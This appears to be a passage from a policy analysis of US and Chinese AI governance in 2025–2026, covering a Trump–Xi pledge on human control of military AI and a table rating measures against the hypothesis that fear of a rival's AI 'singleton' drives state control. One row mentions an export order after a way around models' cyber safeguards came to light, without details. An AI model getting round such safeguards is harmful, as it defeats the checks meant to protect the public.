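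After the Shenzhen meeting later that month, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first described this as covering "any military decisions", but then spoke of "major military actions". The narrower version would leave room for autonomous weapons in smaller operations. Neither version limits how capable an AI system can become or gives either side a way to check what the other is building, so a state could gain a decisive strategic advantage and still have a person approve every attack.

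Disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. An agreement to limit the largest training runs, with inspections, would show much greater concern about a singleton than anything they had agreed by then, because each government would have to give up a possible route to victory to make sure the other could not take it.

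The table rates how well each measure fits the claim that fear of someone else's singleton led the government to seek control.

| Measure | Stated motive | Fit with the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| US commission's call for an AGI programme, 2024 | Reach AGI before China | Strong in motive, but only advice |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Faster science, security and technological dominance | Weak, since companies keep their models |
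| Pentagon's action against Anthropic, 2026 | Reliable military suppliers | Weak for a foreign singleton; partial for fear of a domestic company |
| Export order on Mythos and Fable, June 2026 | National security, after a way around cyber safeguards came to light | Partial in form, weak in motive |
| Proposed public stakes in AI companies, 2026 | Share the gains with the public | Weak |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Responsible self-regulation | Weak, since nobody can enforce it |
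| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Keep the American lead and protect the public | Partial in motive, but no new power over companies |
| H200 sales to China, from December 2025 | Revenue and Chinese dependence on American technology | Against |
| Trump's refusal to "stifle" AI, 2026 | Innovation and American leadership | Against state control, but compatible with fear of China |
| Limits on chips in foreign data centres, November 2026 | Stop companies evading existing controls | Partial, but also fits military competition |
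| Chinese state stakes in AI companies | Industrial growth and political control | Weak |
| Chinese limits on travel and foreign deals | Protect technology and skilled staff | Partial, but also fits industrial policy |
| US-China dialogue and alert channel, 2026 | Prevent accidents and misunderstandings | Weak, since it limits neither side's development |
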